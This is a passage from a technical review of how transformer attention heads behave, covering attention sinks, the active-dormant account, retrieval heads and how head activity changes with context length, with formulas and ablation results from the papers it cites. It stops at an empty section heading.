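# How attention head behaviour changes with context length in transformer models

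## What an attention head does and what it means for one to be inactive

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and its attention heads carry information from one word to another. Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, has 1,024 of them. Many heads look idle on a short prompt. Given a ten-word sentence, such a head puts nearly all of its attention on the first word, whatever that word is, and adds almost nothing to the model's computation. The head may be useless, or ten words may contain nothing for it to work on, in which case it might start contributing somewhere in a ten-thousand-word document. Telling these possibilities apart requires being precise about what a head computes and what counts as an inactive head or a longer context.

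### The computation inside a head

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its results to these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. For each token, an attention head reads from the streams of tokens in the input and adds a vector to that token's stream. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their contributions sum. A head that adds a vector close to zero therefore leaves the stream about as it would be without that head.

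The formula for what a head adds comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what would be relevant at this position, the key is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value is the content that moves if the match succeeds. For the token at position $i$, the head computes

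$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, stops scores from growing with $d_k$. The middle expression, the softmax, turns scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 at each position. The last expression is the head output, the weighted average of the value vectors. Another learned matrix, the output projection, maps the head output to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream.

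The sums stop at $j = i$ because the causal mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Models of this type learn by predicting the next token, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without a mask, a token could attend during training to the token it is supposed to predict. With the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, with weight 1, the second can attend to two tokens, the third to three, and so on.

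Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, stress that a head's output is a convex combination of value vectors, meaning a weighted average whose weights are never negative and sum to 1. A head can therefore do nothing, in the sense of producing an output near zero, only if the value vectors that get most of the weight are tiny or the weighted vectors cancel out.

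### Attending to nothing

Suppose a head looks for numbers and receives four tokens: a start marker, which many models put before the text, then "Bring", "some" and "plums". At the query position, "plums", it has no number to find. If it scores all four tokens equally, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the head outputs a blend of information from all four. This blend is unrelated to numbers, but the head still adds it to the residual stream. Lowering all the scores equally does not prevent this, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them, so four scores of −10 give the same weights as four scores of 0.

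The head can avoid this if one token has both a high score and a tiny value vector. The table shows the same head in three cases. In the third, "six" replaces "some" but has the same value vector, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Token | Value vector | Weight if all scores are 0 | Weight if the start marker scores 5 | Weight if "six" also scores 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | (0.05, 0) | 0.25 | 0.980 | 0.047 |
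| "Bring" | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| "some" or "six" | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.952 |
| "plums" | (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| **Head output** | | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.06, 0.01) | (0.00, 0.95) |

When the start marker has a high score, the head's output vector shrinks to about an eleventh of its former length. The head is in effect off, although its attention weights still sum to 1. It comes back on, without any change to the head itself, once a token with a higher score appears. The weight then moves to that token, and the output is almost exactly that token's value vector.

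Without such a token, the idle heads add noise. *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, a 2026 theory paper, shows this in a simplified mathematical model, where heads that do not focus on the relevant token "have to focus on irrelevant ones".

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the term "attention sink" for a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention though it carries little meaning. They argue that the first tokens take this role because the causal mask lets every later token attend to them. When Llama-2-13B processed a 65,000-token book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave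 5.60, so the benefit of keeping them comes almost entirely from their position rather than their content.

Real sinks have the small value vectors that the example assumes. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that the start marker's value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B are on average much smaller than those of other tokens, and called this a value-state drain. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found the same in Llama-3-8B, and found that the first token's keys are small too. Small keys would normally give small scores, but the first token's scores are high because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, and a dot product depends on the angle between two vectors as well as on their lengths.

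In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token stretches of novels and found that about 60% of attention went to sinks. Oskin's definition of a sink includes newlines and the first 64 positions, so the share going to the first token alone is probably lower. Oskin counted a head as abstaining at a position when at least 90% of its attention there went to sinks. The median head abstained at only 3.8% of positions, and a quarter of the heads abstained at more than 22.6%. So on long prose, most heads in this model seldom switch off completely, even though sinks receive more than half of the attention overall.

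Oskin also took the attention that a head gives to sinks and spread it evenly over the latest 64 tokens. At the two layers where he reports this test, it damaged the model more than setting the head's output to zero. This fits the perplexity result, since the model needs the sink even if it may be able to do without a head that attends mostly to it. Some sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), in a review of models that process images as well as text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

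An attention head is inactive on a given input if its contribution is negligible by some stated measure. The measure has to be stated because the heads that put a high weight on the first token are not always the ones with a small output. The input has to be stated too. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues estimated that more than 12% of heads are inactive on average across 14 models, they identified the inactive heads separately for each forward pass (one run of a model over an input).

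### Early signs of unused attention

Researchers noticed this pattern years before it was named. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT, an early language model that has no causal mask and so reads text in both directions, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. If attention had been spread evenly, the separator would have received about 1/64 of it.

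Clark and colleagues doubted one explanation, that the separator gathers a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because at the separator itself the heads spent over 90% of their attention on separators and very little on the passage. They preferred to explain the separator as a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs, and for words that were not nouns it mostly attended to the separator. This is a single case, but it suggests that a head can have a specific function and still be inactive most of the time. A gradient test covering all the heads also showed that, from layer 5 on, small changes in attention to the separator barely affected BERT's predictions.

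GPT-2, which does have a causal mask, uses the first token instead. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention in GPT-2 small on Wikipedia sentences averaging 27.7 tokens. The first token received 57% of the attention, and over 97% in some heads. In a 28-token sentence, it would receive about 14% if each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. They called this "null attention", suggested that tokens attend to the first token when nothing else in the sentence is relevant, and excluded it from the rest of their analysis.

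Elhage and colleagues later described how one type of head, the induction head, works in two-layer models they trained. It searches the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If there is no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the first token and does nothing.

Other groups studied unused heads by removing them. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder (the half that reads the source sentence), one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. When they removed many heads together, the translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that.

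Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model by training the encoder to use fewer heads. This lowered the model's BLEU score, a standard 0-to-100 measure of translation quality, by 0.15. The heads that remained longest had recognizable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's object.

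A head can be active and still removable if another head can do the same work, so these results do not show how many heads are useless. In Voita and colleagues' experiment, the remaining encoder heads also had further training in which to adapt. The experiments also removed the same heads for every sentence. Michel and colleagues warned that their results hold for specific and rather small test sets, though the effects of removing single heads correlated at above 0.5 with the effects on text from another domain. More recently, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the heads with the highest first-token attention consistently matter least when removed, especially in deeper layers. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites attribution studies in which a head's effect depends on the context, so a removal result from one kind of text may not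 hold for another.

### Three meanings of "longer"

Whether idle heads wake up on longer text sounds like one question, but "longer" can refer to three quantities.

Context length is the number of tokens in the input to a forward pass, and query position is the place in that input of the token that is attending. In a standard causal model, the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the token at position 50 has the same attention weights whether the input ends there or continues for another 2,000 tokens. If a head's average over the whole input shifts as the input grows, the entire shift comes from the new, later query positions. A score taken only at the last token and a score averaged over all tokens can therefore give quite different impressions of the same head.

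Training length is the number of tokens per sequence during training, and it does not change with the user's prompt. Gu and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and measured attention sinks on sequences of 64 tokens. They kept the test length constant because their sink measure tends to fall as inputs get longer.

The distinctions matter for interpretability, the effort to work out what the parts of a model do, because much of the familiar evidence about sinks comes from very short text. Xiao and colleagues illustrated the sink in Llama-2-7B with 16-token sentences, although the model's training length is about 4,000 tokens. The example prompt in Guo and colleagues has nine tokens. An auditor who catalogued heads on such short prompts, and saw no harm from zeroing the inactive ones, could easily but wrongly conclude that a head that acts only on long documents is unnecessary.

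Oskin identified 16 heads in Mistral-7B that copy from an earlier occurrence of the current word, and 13 of them turned up again when he repeated the selection on different novels. He takes them to be retrieval heads, which attend to a token in the context as the model copies it into its output. A ten-word prompt seldom repeats a word, so it would give these heads very little to copy, and they might look inactive. A short test can also miss some attention sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found extra sinks at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 while DeepSeek-14B worked on competition mathematics, though not every model has them.

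Researchers hold three views of what decides whether a head is active. On the active-dormant account, a head stays inactive, attending to the sink, until the text contains something its function applies to. A second view is that heads have fixed jobs, so a head that contributes nothing on a short input will also contribute nothing on a long one. The third view is that the set of working heads depends on the context, so a list of inactive heads from one input may not hold for the next.

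## The view that heads idle until the text gives them work

Guo and colleagues proposed the active-dormant account, which classifies a head separately at each token. A head is active at a token if it adds substantially to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little. It goes dormant wherever the model can predict the next token well without it and information from earlier tokens would only make the prediction worse.

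### A task with two rules

Guo and colleagues first studied this in a small model with a single head, which they trained on an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each text is a start marker followed by a string of characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from how often characters follow each other in a small collection of Shakespeare. The three most frequent characters, "t", "e" and the space, act as triggers. The character after a trigger repeats the one before it, so "he" is followed by another "h".

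The ordinary rule depends only on the current character, so the model can apply it in its MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. Copying requires information from the preceding position, which only attention can supply.

The model had one layer, with one attention head and one MLP, and was trained on 256-character sequences until its predictions were close to the best possible. The head attends mainly to the preceding character at the three trigger characters, and mostly to the start marker at the other 61. The start marker has the smallest value vector in the sequence. Trigger characters also act as sinks on some inputs.

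Guo and colleagues then ablated each part by setting its output to zero. Without the head, the model did worse than random guessing after triggers, but its predictions after ordinary characters were as good as before. Without the MLP, its predictions were close to random after ordinary characters but still much better than random after triggers. So the model needs the head only at the triggers, which are a minority of the characters.

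This division of labour is built into the task, so it is unsurprising that the model learned it. But the toy model also explains how the head comes to switch off so completely.

### How the sink grows during training

For the mathematical analysis, Guo and colleagues simplified the model further. They assumed that the MLP already predicts ordinary characters perfectly, and that at these characters every token except the start marker has an attention score of zero. After an ordinary character $v$, the model's output is then

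$$\log p_v \;+\; \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta \;+\; \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,e_k .$$

Here $p_v$ is the vector of correct probabilities for the next character, $\alpha$ is the score of the start marker, $\beta$ is its value vector and $M$ is the number of other tokens. In the sum, $M_k$ is the number of times character $k$ has occurred, $\xi_k$ is the size of its value vector and $e_k$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for that character.

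The first term is the right answer, so anything the head adds can only do harm. The last term raises the predicted probability of characters that have occurred often, which is an error. Increasing $\alpha$ shrinks this term, and training pushes $\alpha$ up as long as some error remains. The push weakens in proportion to $e^{-2\alpha}$, which gives

$$\alpha(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t ,$$

where $t$ is training time, not text length. Each doubling of training time adds about 0.35 to the score.

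Training also changes the start marker's value vector, $\beta$. Once most of the attention goes to the start marker, a large $\beta$ would distort the prediction, so training moves $\beta$ towards a vector whose entries are all nearly equal. Adding the same number to every entry of the output does not affect the predicted probabilities. If $\beta$ starts out random, this also shortens it, to roughly one eighth of its initial length for a vocabulary of 64. Guo and colleagues call the process mutual reinforcement, because a small value vector makes the start marker a better place to put attention, and more attention there makes the vector smaller.

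The actual one-layer model partly followed this pattern. Both kinds of prediction error were close to zero after 1,000 training steps, but the sink score kept rising. It grew roughly as the logarithm of training time up to 10,000 steps, then faster than the theory predicts, and levelled off at around 100,000 steps. In OLMo-7B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, attention to the sinks in layer 24 rose early and then stayed above 90%, while the sinks' value vectors shrank. Guo and colleagues consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive. They measured OLMo on a two-sentence prompt and Wikipedia passages cut to eight tokens, so these measurements don't show whether the dormant heads would become active in a longer text.

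The theory does not prove that a head needs a strong sink to switch off. In the simplified model, the start marker's value vector can cancel the unwanted term exactly at any value of $\alpha$, because Guo and colleagues treat the character counts as fixed. In real text, the content a head must cancel varies from one input to the next. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) analyses a task with varying content, where the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. It proves that a single-layer model can do this with almost no error only if it puts nearly all its attention on the start marker at every non-trigger position. The only alternative, giving ordinary tokens tiny value vectors, would leave the head with nothing to average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the paper proves only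 that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

### A head in Llama-2-7B that responds to code

Guo and colleagues' best evidence from a full-size model concerns one head in Llama-2-7B. This head attends to the sink on samples from Wikipedia, but on samples from GitHub, which are mostly code, its attention spreads over many tokens in varied patterns. Setting the head's value vectors to zero made the model's predictions significantly worse on GitHub but hardly changed them on Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues plot the change in loss (the model's prediction error) but do not state its size in the text.

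The head is number 25 in layer 16, or L16H25. One sentence in the paper has L16H26, but this appears to be a slip, since the introduction, the figure caption, the appendix and the rest of that passage all have L16H25. Guo and colleagues count from zero, so counting from one, it is the 26th head of the 17th layer.

The ablation is more convincing than the attention patterns, which come from three random samples per domain. It shows that the head's output matters on code but isn't needed on Wikipedia, as the active-dormant account predicts.

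Guo and colleagues write that many heads behave like this, but they show only two besides head 25, which they chose because its condition is easy to interpret. Head 28 in the same layer shows the opposite pattern, with more activity on Wikipedia and more dormancy on GitHub. Head 20 is dormant on some inputs and active on others, with no visible difference between the two domains, and nobody has identified its trigger, if it has one.

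*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common such heads may be. It counts heads that, like the one in the toy model, put at least 60% of their attention on the sink and the preceding token together, with at least 10% on each. On a mixture of simple stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia and Python code, 16% of heads qualified in GPT-2, 13% in Llama-3.1-8B and 21% in Gemma 7B. A head that divided its attention between the two in the same way at every position would also qualify, so these percentages are at best an upper limit on the share of heads that switch between the sink and the preceding token.

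### Why a model might need inactive heads

Guo and colleagues explain how a head becomes dormant. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that models benefit from having many dormant heads. Attention blends the vectors of different tokens. If every head in every layer did this at full strength, the vectors would become more and more alike, and the model would lose information about which token was which. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing and expect it to get worse with more layers and longer contexts. Heads that attend to a sink slow the mixing because they add almost nothing to the tokens' vectors.

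Their formal argument asks how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers. They prove the upper bound

$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{a}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{a}^{(1)} .$$

A path is a route that information can take from $i$ to $j$, with one step per layer. Each factor $\bar{a}$ is the attention weight on that step, summed over the layer's heads, with an extra term if the information stays at the same token. The constant $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change. Sinks make the factors small. With one head per layer, a path that moves between tokens three times contributes about 0.016 to the sum if each move has a weight of 0.25, but less than a millionth if each has a weight of 0.007.

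A lower upper bound does not guarantee a smaller effect, and the derivation does not account for how changing the input also changes the attention weights. Barbero and colleagues therefore tested the idea on Gemma 7B. In a paragraph about Shakespeare, they replaced "greatest" with "best" and tracked how far the change spread through the model. It spread much further when they removed the start marker, and with it the usual sink. In another test, they asked the model to add up longer and longer lists of numbers. The tokens' vectors were more alike without the start marker than with it, and this difference grew as the prompt got longer.

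Removing the start marker may damage the model in ways other than increasing the mixing, which is a weakness of these experiments. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a start marker always in first place and then left it out, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker to a similar degree, this damage could cause part of the extra spread.

The argument also predicts that larger models have more inactive heads. Barbero and colleagues measured attention on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, 46% of heads gave the start marker at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 78% in the 405B version, which has about four times as many layers. Small models they trained on longer sequences also developed more sinks.

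A model could limit mixing just as well with a fixed set of heads that never do anything, so the need to avoid over-mixing does not determine which heads should be inactive on a particular text. Barbero and colleagues support the active-dormant account more directly with an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the preceding token if it is an apostrophe and to the start marker otherwise. Of the tokens in the example, the start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest. Barbero and colleagues compare the head to an "if-else" statement and regard it as a real case of the Bigram-Backcopy task.

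### What the view predicts for longer texts

If triggers determine when a head is active, context length affects the head only through what the added text contains. Adding ten thousand words of encyclopedia prose should leave head 25 in Llama-2-7B dormant, but adding a short piece of code should activate it.

A longer text is more likely to contain any given trigger. Suppose a head responds to a word that occurs once every 500 tokens on average. A 64-token text has about a 12% chance of containing the word, and a 2,048-token text has about a 98% chance. The head would seem inactive on most short prompts but be active somewhere in almost every long document. Its average activity per token would still be the same in both, because the word is equally frequent in short and long texts.

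Some triggers become more frequent as a text goes on. An induction head can activate only if the current token has appeared earlier, which is more likely at later positions. Its average activity per token should therefore rise with length. Under the active-dormant account, the effect of length should differ between heads, depending on what activates them.

The simplified model of Guo and colleagues also implies that a longer context can draw attention away from the start marker without any trigger. At an ordinary character, the start marker's weight is $e^{\alpha}/(e^{\alpha}+M)$, which falls as the number of other tokens $M$ grows. If the start marker receives 99% of the attention with 256 other tokens, it receives only about 50% with 25,000, provided the scores stay the same. The head would then add a blend of irrelevant tokens to the residual stream, even though no trigger is present.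 Barbero and colleagues similarly expect the two modes of their apostrophe head to blur eventually as the context grows. A lower weight on the first token in a very long text is therefore weak evidence that a head is responding to a trigger.

The account also explains less about heads without a specific trigger. Oskin took the attention that heads in Mistral-7B give to tokens other than sinks and sorted it by the operation it performs. For the median head, the main operation accounted for less than a quarter of this attention. At almost any point in a long text, at least one of such a head's many operations will apply, which fits Oskin's finding that the median head rarely abstains on novels. The apostrophe head may be unusual in having a single, clear trigger.

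### A test across kinds of text

Gu and colleagues found almost no difference in the number of sink heads between code and prose, though one might expect a difference if heads respond to what a text contains. They took 100 samples from each of 17 kinds of text, including GitHub code, Wikipedia, patents, e-mails and chat logs, and ran them through GPT-2 XL, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each kind, they calculated the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded a threshold. The kind of text had a negligible effect at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, and a small one at 0.4.

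This result does not contradict Guo and colleagues, because the share can stay the same while the heads that make it up change. In layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, one of heads 25 and 28 is more active on code and the other on prose. If switching from code to prose moved one head above the threshold and the other below it, the share would not change.

However, only a limited number of heads can switch in this way. At a threshold of 0.3, about 92% of heads in Llama-2-7B count as sink heads on ordinary text. If the share is the same for code and for prose, at most about 15% of heads can be sink heads on one and not on the other. In Llama-3-8B, where the share is 99%, the limit is about 2%. If many more heads than this changed their behaviour between kinds of text, the additional heads would have to do so while staying above the threshold.

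That is quite possible, because the threshold is low. A head whose average weight on the first token fell from 0.95 on prose to 0.40 on code would count as a sink head on both, despite the large change in its behaviour. Averaging over positions also hides changes from token to token, which the active-dormant account is about. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) uses a measure closer to the account in its experiments with two-layer models. It averages the weight on the start marker only over positions where the model has no information to predict from, and classes a head as a sink head if that average exceeds 0.9.

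Gu and colleagues also tested inputs made of a single token repeated 64 times, and the share of sink heads fell to zero in Mistral-7B and both Llama models. The heads could still have been idle. They prove that in models of this type, every copy of the token has the same internal vector as the first. Every copy therefore has the same value vector too, and a head outputs that vector however it divides its attention. If the vector is as small as the first token's usually is, the head still adds almost nothing.

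Results on random tokens are harder to reconcile with the active-dormant account. A random sequence has no grammar or meaning, so most heads should be active less often than on normal text, and sinks should be more common. But the share of sink heads fell from 97% to 75% in Mistral-7B and from 99% to 91% in Llama-3-8B, with smaller declines in the other two models. The account could still hold if random sequences contain many triggers by accident, or if heads respond unpredictably to input so unlike their training data, but it doesn't predict either.

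## The view that heads have fixed jobs at every length

Gu and colleagues found that the share of sink heads hardly depends on the kind of text, so perhaps the text does not determine which heads are active. A model's weights do not change while it processes an input, so the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values are the same for a ten-word prompt and a ten-thousand-word document. On the fixed-role view, these matrices give each head one job. The strict form of the view implies that a head idle on a short input stays idle on a long one. A more defensible version is that each head's job stays the same and length changes only how often that job is needed.

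Fixed weights do not establish even the weaker version of this view, because a head can compute very different things from different inputs. Supporting the view requires evidence that a head behaves consistently enough for a researcher to label it once and rely on the label at other lengths. The best evidence of this kind concerns heads that copy information from far back in the text.

### Heads that copy from the context

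In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified retrieval heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester inserts a short sentence, the needle, into a long, unrelated text, the haystack, and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle was the claim that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. They checked that the model could not answer from memory, so a correct answer had to come from the context.

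While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if its highest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model outputs that same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Suppose the needle has ten tokens. As the model writes "sandwich", the head gives 0.4 of its attention to "sandwich" in the needle and less to every other token. This counts as a copy. As the model writes "Park", the head gives 0.45 to "Park" in the needle and 0.5 to the first token of the text. This does not count, because the first token gets more attention than "Park". If the head copies six of the ten tokens, its score is 0.6.

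Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. They report the share of such heads as under 5% in their abstract and about 3% to 6% in their detailed results, with little difference between models. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero, though these heads may still do work other than copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) also notes that the score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning.

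### What the model loses without them

When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores, about 5% of the total, performance on the needle-in-a-haystack test fell below 50 out of 100 in every model. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. A model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluent English, but it incorrectly answered the San Francisco question with "go to the beach".

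The damage from masking retrieval heads depends on whether the task requires looking something up. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking them lowered the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) on questions about news articles by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another, while masking other heads had no significant effect. On benchmarks that included school mathematics problems, masking retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered immediately but did considerable harm when it reasoned step by step, which requires going back to the question and earlier steps.

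This is good evidence for the weaker version of the view. The heads that retrieve a fact planted among thousands of tokens also matter for school mathematics problems, which are only a few sentences long. They seem to respond to the need to look back at earlier text, which arises more often in long documents.

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, got a sharper result on a newer model, OLMo-2-7B. Masking its 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy on the needle test from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads did not change it. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, between 4.1% and 8.5% of heads qualified as retrieval heads.

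But which heads count as retrieval heads depends on the test. Bayram found between 81 and 95 of them in OLMo-2-7B, depending on which context lengths each run used. The choice of detector mattered far more. One detector checked where a head attended just before the answer, and the other checked where it attended from the answer's tokens. Of the heads that either detector picked out, both picked out only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. The evidence that models have heads specialized for copying is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular list of them.

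### The same heads in models trained on longer text

Developers often train a model on short sequences first and extend it to longer ones later. The model's retrieval heads seem to stay largely the same after this extension, which suggests that long inputs don't require new ones. Wu and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with a version extended from about 4,000 to 80,000 tokens, and other base models with their extended or chat-trained versions. The retrieval scores of corresponding heads had a correlation above 0.8 within each pair, compared with less than 0.1 between models from different families.

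The low correlation between families is expected because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but it does show that the high correlations don't arise merely because every model has its retrieval heads in the same layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the first, short-sequence stage of training creates these heads and that later training reuses them. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) found in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* that wider heads improve long-context retrieval even when the attention projections are frozen during the long-sequence stage, so other parts of the model may adapt as well.

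The comparison shows that most retrieval heads remain retrieval heads after further training. But each head's score is an average over all the lengths tested, so a head could still score differently at 1,000 tokens than at 50,000.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) connects short inputs with long ones more directly, through a training experiment. Ma and Okazaki identified retrieval heads on inputs of at most 5,000 tokens, collected a model's responses to ordinary chat prompts with and without those heads, and trained the model to prefer the responses it gave with them. The prompts averaged only 64 tokens and the responses 495, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, rose from 46.40 to 48.68 on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The same procedure with randomly chosen heads raised it only to 47.04.

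In Llama-3.1-8B, heads identified on short inputs appear to matter on inputs at least 25 times as long. The evidence is indirect, since the training could have changed any part of the model. It is weaker for Qwen3-8B, where masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads at 128,000 tokens. Ma and Okazaki attribute the weaker results to retrieval being spread over more heads in Qwen3-8B, so the others can compensate when some are missing.

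### Reading a head's role from its weights

If the weights determine a head's job, researchers should be able to work out that job without running the model. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, did this for 20 operations in six language models, and their estimates correlated with what the heads output on actual inputs. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, used weights to predict which heads need access to distant tokens.

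They first measured how far back each head in Qwen2.5-7B attends on average, at context lengths from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. Heat maps of these distances, with one cell per head, look largely the same at every length. The heads that attend furthest back at 4,000 tokens are mostly the same ones that do at 100,000.

In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give examples of such consistency in individual heads of Llama-3-8B. They calculated the effective number of tokens a head attends to, $1/\sum_j a_{ij}^2$, which is 200 if the head divides its attention equally among 200 tokens and 1 if it puts all its attention on one. For a head in the first layer, this number grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. For head 17 in layer 29, it stayed between 1 and 2 throughout. Both heads behaved consistently, but for the first this meant attending to more tokens as the text grew.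 The measure doesn't show which tokens receive the attention, so the second head could be precisely selecting relevant tokens or simply attending to the sink.

To predict a head's range from its weights, Yang and colleagues start from the attention score. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors that a head receives from two tokens, then, leaving aside scaling and position, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

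$$x_j^{\top} M_h\, x_i, \qquad M_h = W_K^{\top} W_Q ,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Everything specific to the head is in $M_h$. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate matching patterns. Each pattern pairs a feature of the attending token with a feature of the token it may attend to, and a number $\sigma_k$ gives its strength. The effective rank measures how many of the patterns matter:

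$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

A head with four equally strong patterns has an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Yang and colleagues classify heads with a low effective rank as retrieval heads, reasoning that a few dominant patterns allow a head to search the whole text for specific content. They classify the others as streaming heads, which attend mainly to sinks and recent tokens. This reasoning is only an intuition, but heads with a low effective rank did tend to attend over longer distances in both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

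The formula leaves out position, although these models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. Yang and colleagues added the rotation for distances of up to 128,000 tokens, and the ranking of heads barely changed. Its rank correlation with the original ranking was above 0.98 in all three models they checked.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the model needs the heads they had picked. They hid a passkey in a 32,000-token text, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recall it, and limited more and more heads to attending to the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they started with the heads of lowest effective rank, and hardly changed when they started with those of highest effective rank. A random order gave results in between. Heads in this model share keys and values in groups of four, and they restricted whole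 groups, so the test cannot separate the roles of heads within a group.

They also gave half the heads access to the whole text and restricted the other half, then ran the models on LongBench, a set of 21 tasks, with inputs of up to about 32,000 tokens. The table gives the average scores.

| Heads with access to the whole text | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48.65 | 39.10 | 37.94 |
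| Half, with the lowest effective rank | 47.55 | 38.78 | 34.95 |
| Half, chosen at random | 30.89 | 29.53 | 25.57 |
| Half, with the highest effective rank | 23.31 | 21.45 | 23.52 |

Choosing heads by their weights works far better than choosing them at random. The loss is largest in Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the stable distance maps. Its score on artificial retrieval tasks fell from 28.51 to 19.11, so even there some of the restricted heads must have been using long-range context.

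### A fixed split in practice

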